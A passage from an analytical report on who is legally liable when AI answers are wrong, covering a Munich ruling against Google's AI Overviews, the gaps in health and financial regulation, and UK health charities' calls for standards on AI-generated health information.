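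The judges compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher can be liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an Overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link. In the experiments, most of Theta's users never opened a link, which supports the judges' view of how people behave. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) also cites Pew research that found people are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears.

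The press reported the decision in June, and Google said it would appeal. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the company told journalists it invests heavily in quality and that "the vast majority" of answers are accurate. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Google also described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors". Both statements may be true, but neither helps a user who can't tell which answers are inaccurate.

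German courts disagree on how far Google is liable for its AI Overviews. Days after the Munich decision, judges in Berlin heard a case with a different background and treated the Overviews as a kind of search result, for which Google has only limited liability, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*.

The Munich decision is also narrower than some headlines suggested. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes it as an interim injunction over an ordinary kind of falsehood and considers only the court's theory of liability unusual. The injunction protects the reputation of the companies the Overview described. It gives no compensation to people who acted on a wrong answer, and a wrong calorie count doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

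The theory could still matter for wrong figures if other courts adopt it. A company that is responsible for an AI answer as its own statement can't easily blame the source website. But someone who lost money because of a wrong pension limit would probably still have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and that the figure caused the loss. The liver test summaries raise another difficulty, because a reference range that an AI copies accurately from a website may mislead the reader but is not a new claim like the invented link between the publisher and a scam.

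Techdirt argues that such liability could drive AI products out of some countries, because no company can guarantee that every answer is correct. Google could withdraw its Overviews from Germany and still offer a search engine, but a chatbot consists almost entirely of AI-written answers. The judges considered a similar objection from Google, that liability would make AI in search impossible, but Google offered no evidence for it. The judges also suggested that a company might have to check a statement only after someone reports it. Even under this much lighter duty, Google would have lost, because the publisher had complained twice.

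A rule based on complaints would work less well for everyday figures. A company has a strong reason to notice when an AI links it to fraud, but someone who gets the wrong calorie count for a curry usually doesn't know there is anything to report.

### Rules on health and money

The main rules on medical software and financial advice were not written for general chatbots. They depend largely on what a product is for or what service a firm provides, and less on whether a particular figure is right.

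In the EU and the UK, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. US law also starts from the intended use and excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. An app sold for calculating insulin doses therefore counts as a medical device. A general chatbot may not, even if someone uses its carbohydrate estimate to choose the same dose. The risk to that person depends on what they do with the number, whatever the company intended.

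Financial rules leave a similar gap. In the UK and the EU, a firm generally needs authorisation to recommend particular investments as suitable for a client, but not to provide general information. In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people and firms in the business of giving paid advice about securities. A chatbot that tells a saver to buy a named fund comes much closer to giving regulated advice than one that gets the ISA allowance wrong by £5,000. Yet the saver may have less reason to question the allowance, because it looks like a plain fact.

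The EU's AI Act offers little to people who have already been harmed. The Munich judges found that the parts then in force gave the publishers only the right to complain to a regulator, beyond their rights under other laws. In the US, the lawsuits against OpenAI over medical advice may show how far general laws on harm and professional licences apply to chatbots.

British health charities want the government to fill part of this gap. In early November 2026, they sent an open letter to Kanishka Narayan, the UK's Minister for AI. The Patient Information Forum led the campaign, and Liver UK lists Macmillan, Cancer Research UK, Marie Curie and the British Heart Foundation among the other organisations involved. They ask for safety standards for AI-generated health information, answers based on trusted UK sources, and directions to support services. They also want someone to monitor how this information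 affects patient safety and health inequalities.

Using UK sources would prevent one common error, in which a British patient gets an American reference range in different units. It wouldn't help a woman who gets the correct British range for men. A useful standard would therefore also have to require answers to state whom a figure applies to and, preferably, that the reader's own laboratory report takes priority.

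Some of the campaign's statistics are weaker than they sound. Liver UK reports that more than one in three people aged 18 to 24 know someone who has come to serious harm after a health decision based on false or misleading information. That figure covers all misinformation, not only from AI, and many respondents may know the same person. Liver UK also reports that six in ten UK clinicians have had to correct AI-generated misinformation. This is more relevant, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how serious the errors were. The charities also have an interest in the outcome, since they publish health information and people increasingly read AI answers without visiting their websites.

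The request for monitoring is the strongest part of the letter, because a regulator can't tell whether a standard works without knowing how often wrong answers lead to harm. Hospitals could start by asking patients whether they followed a chatbot's advice and recording their replies. Investigators would need the conversation to find out what the chatbot told them, but the patient may have deleted it and the company may be unwilling to release it.
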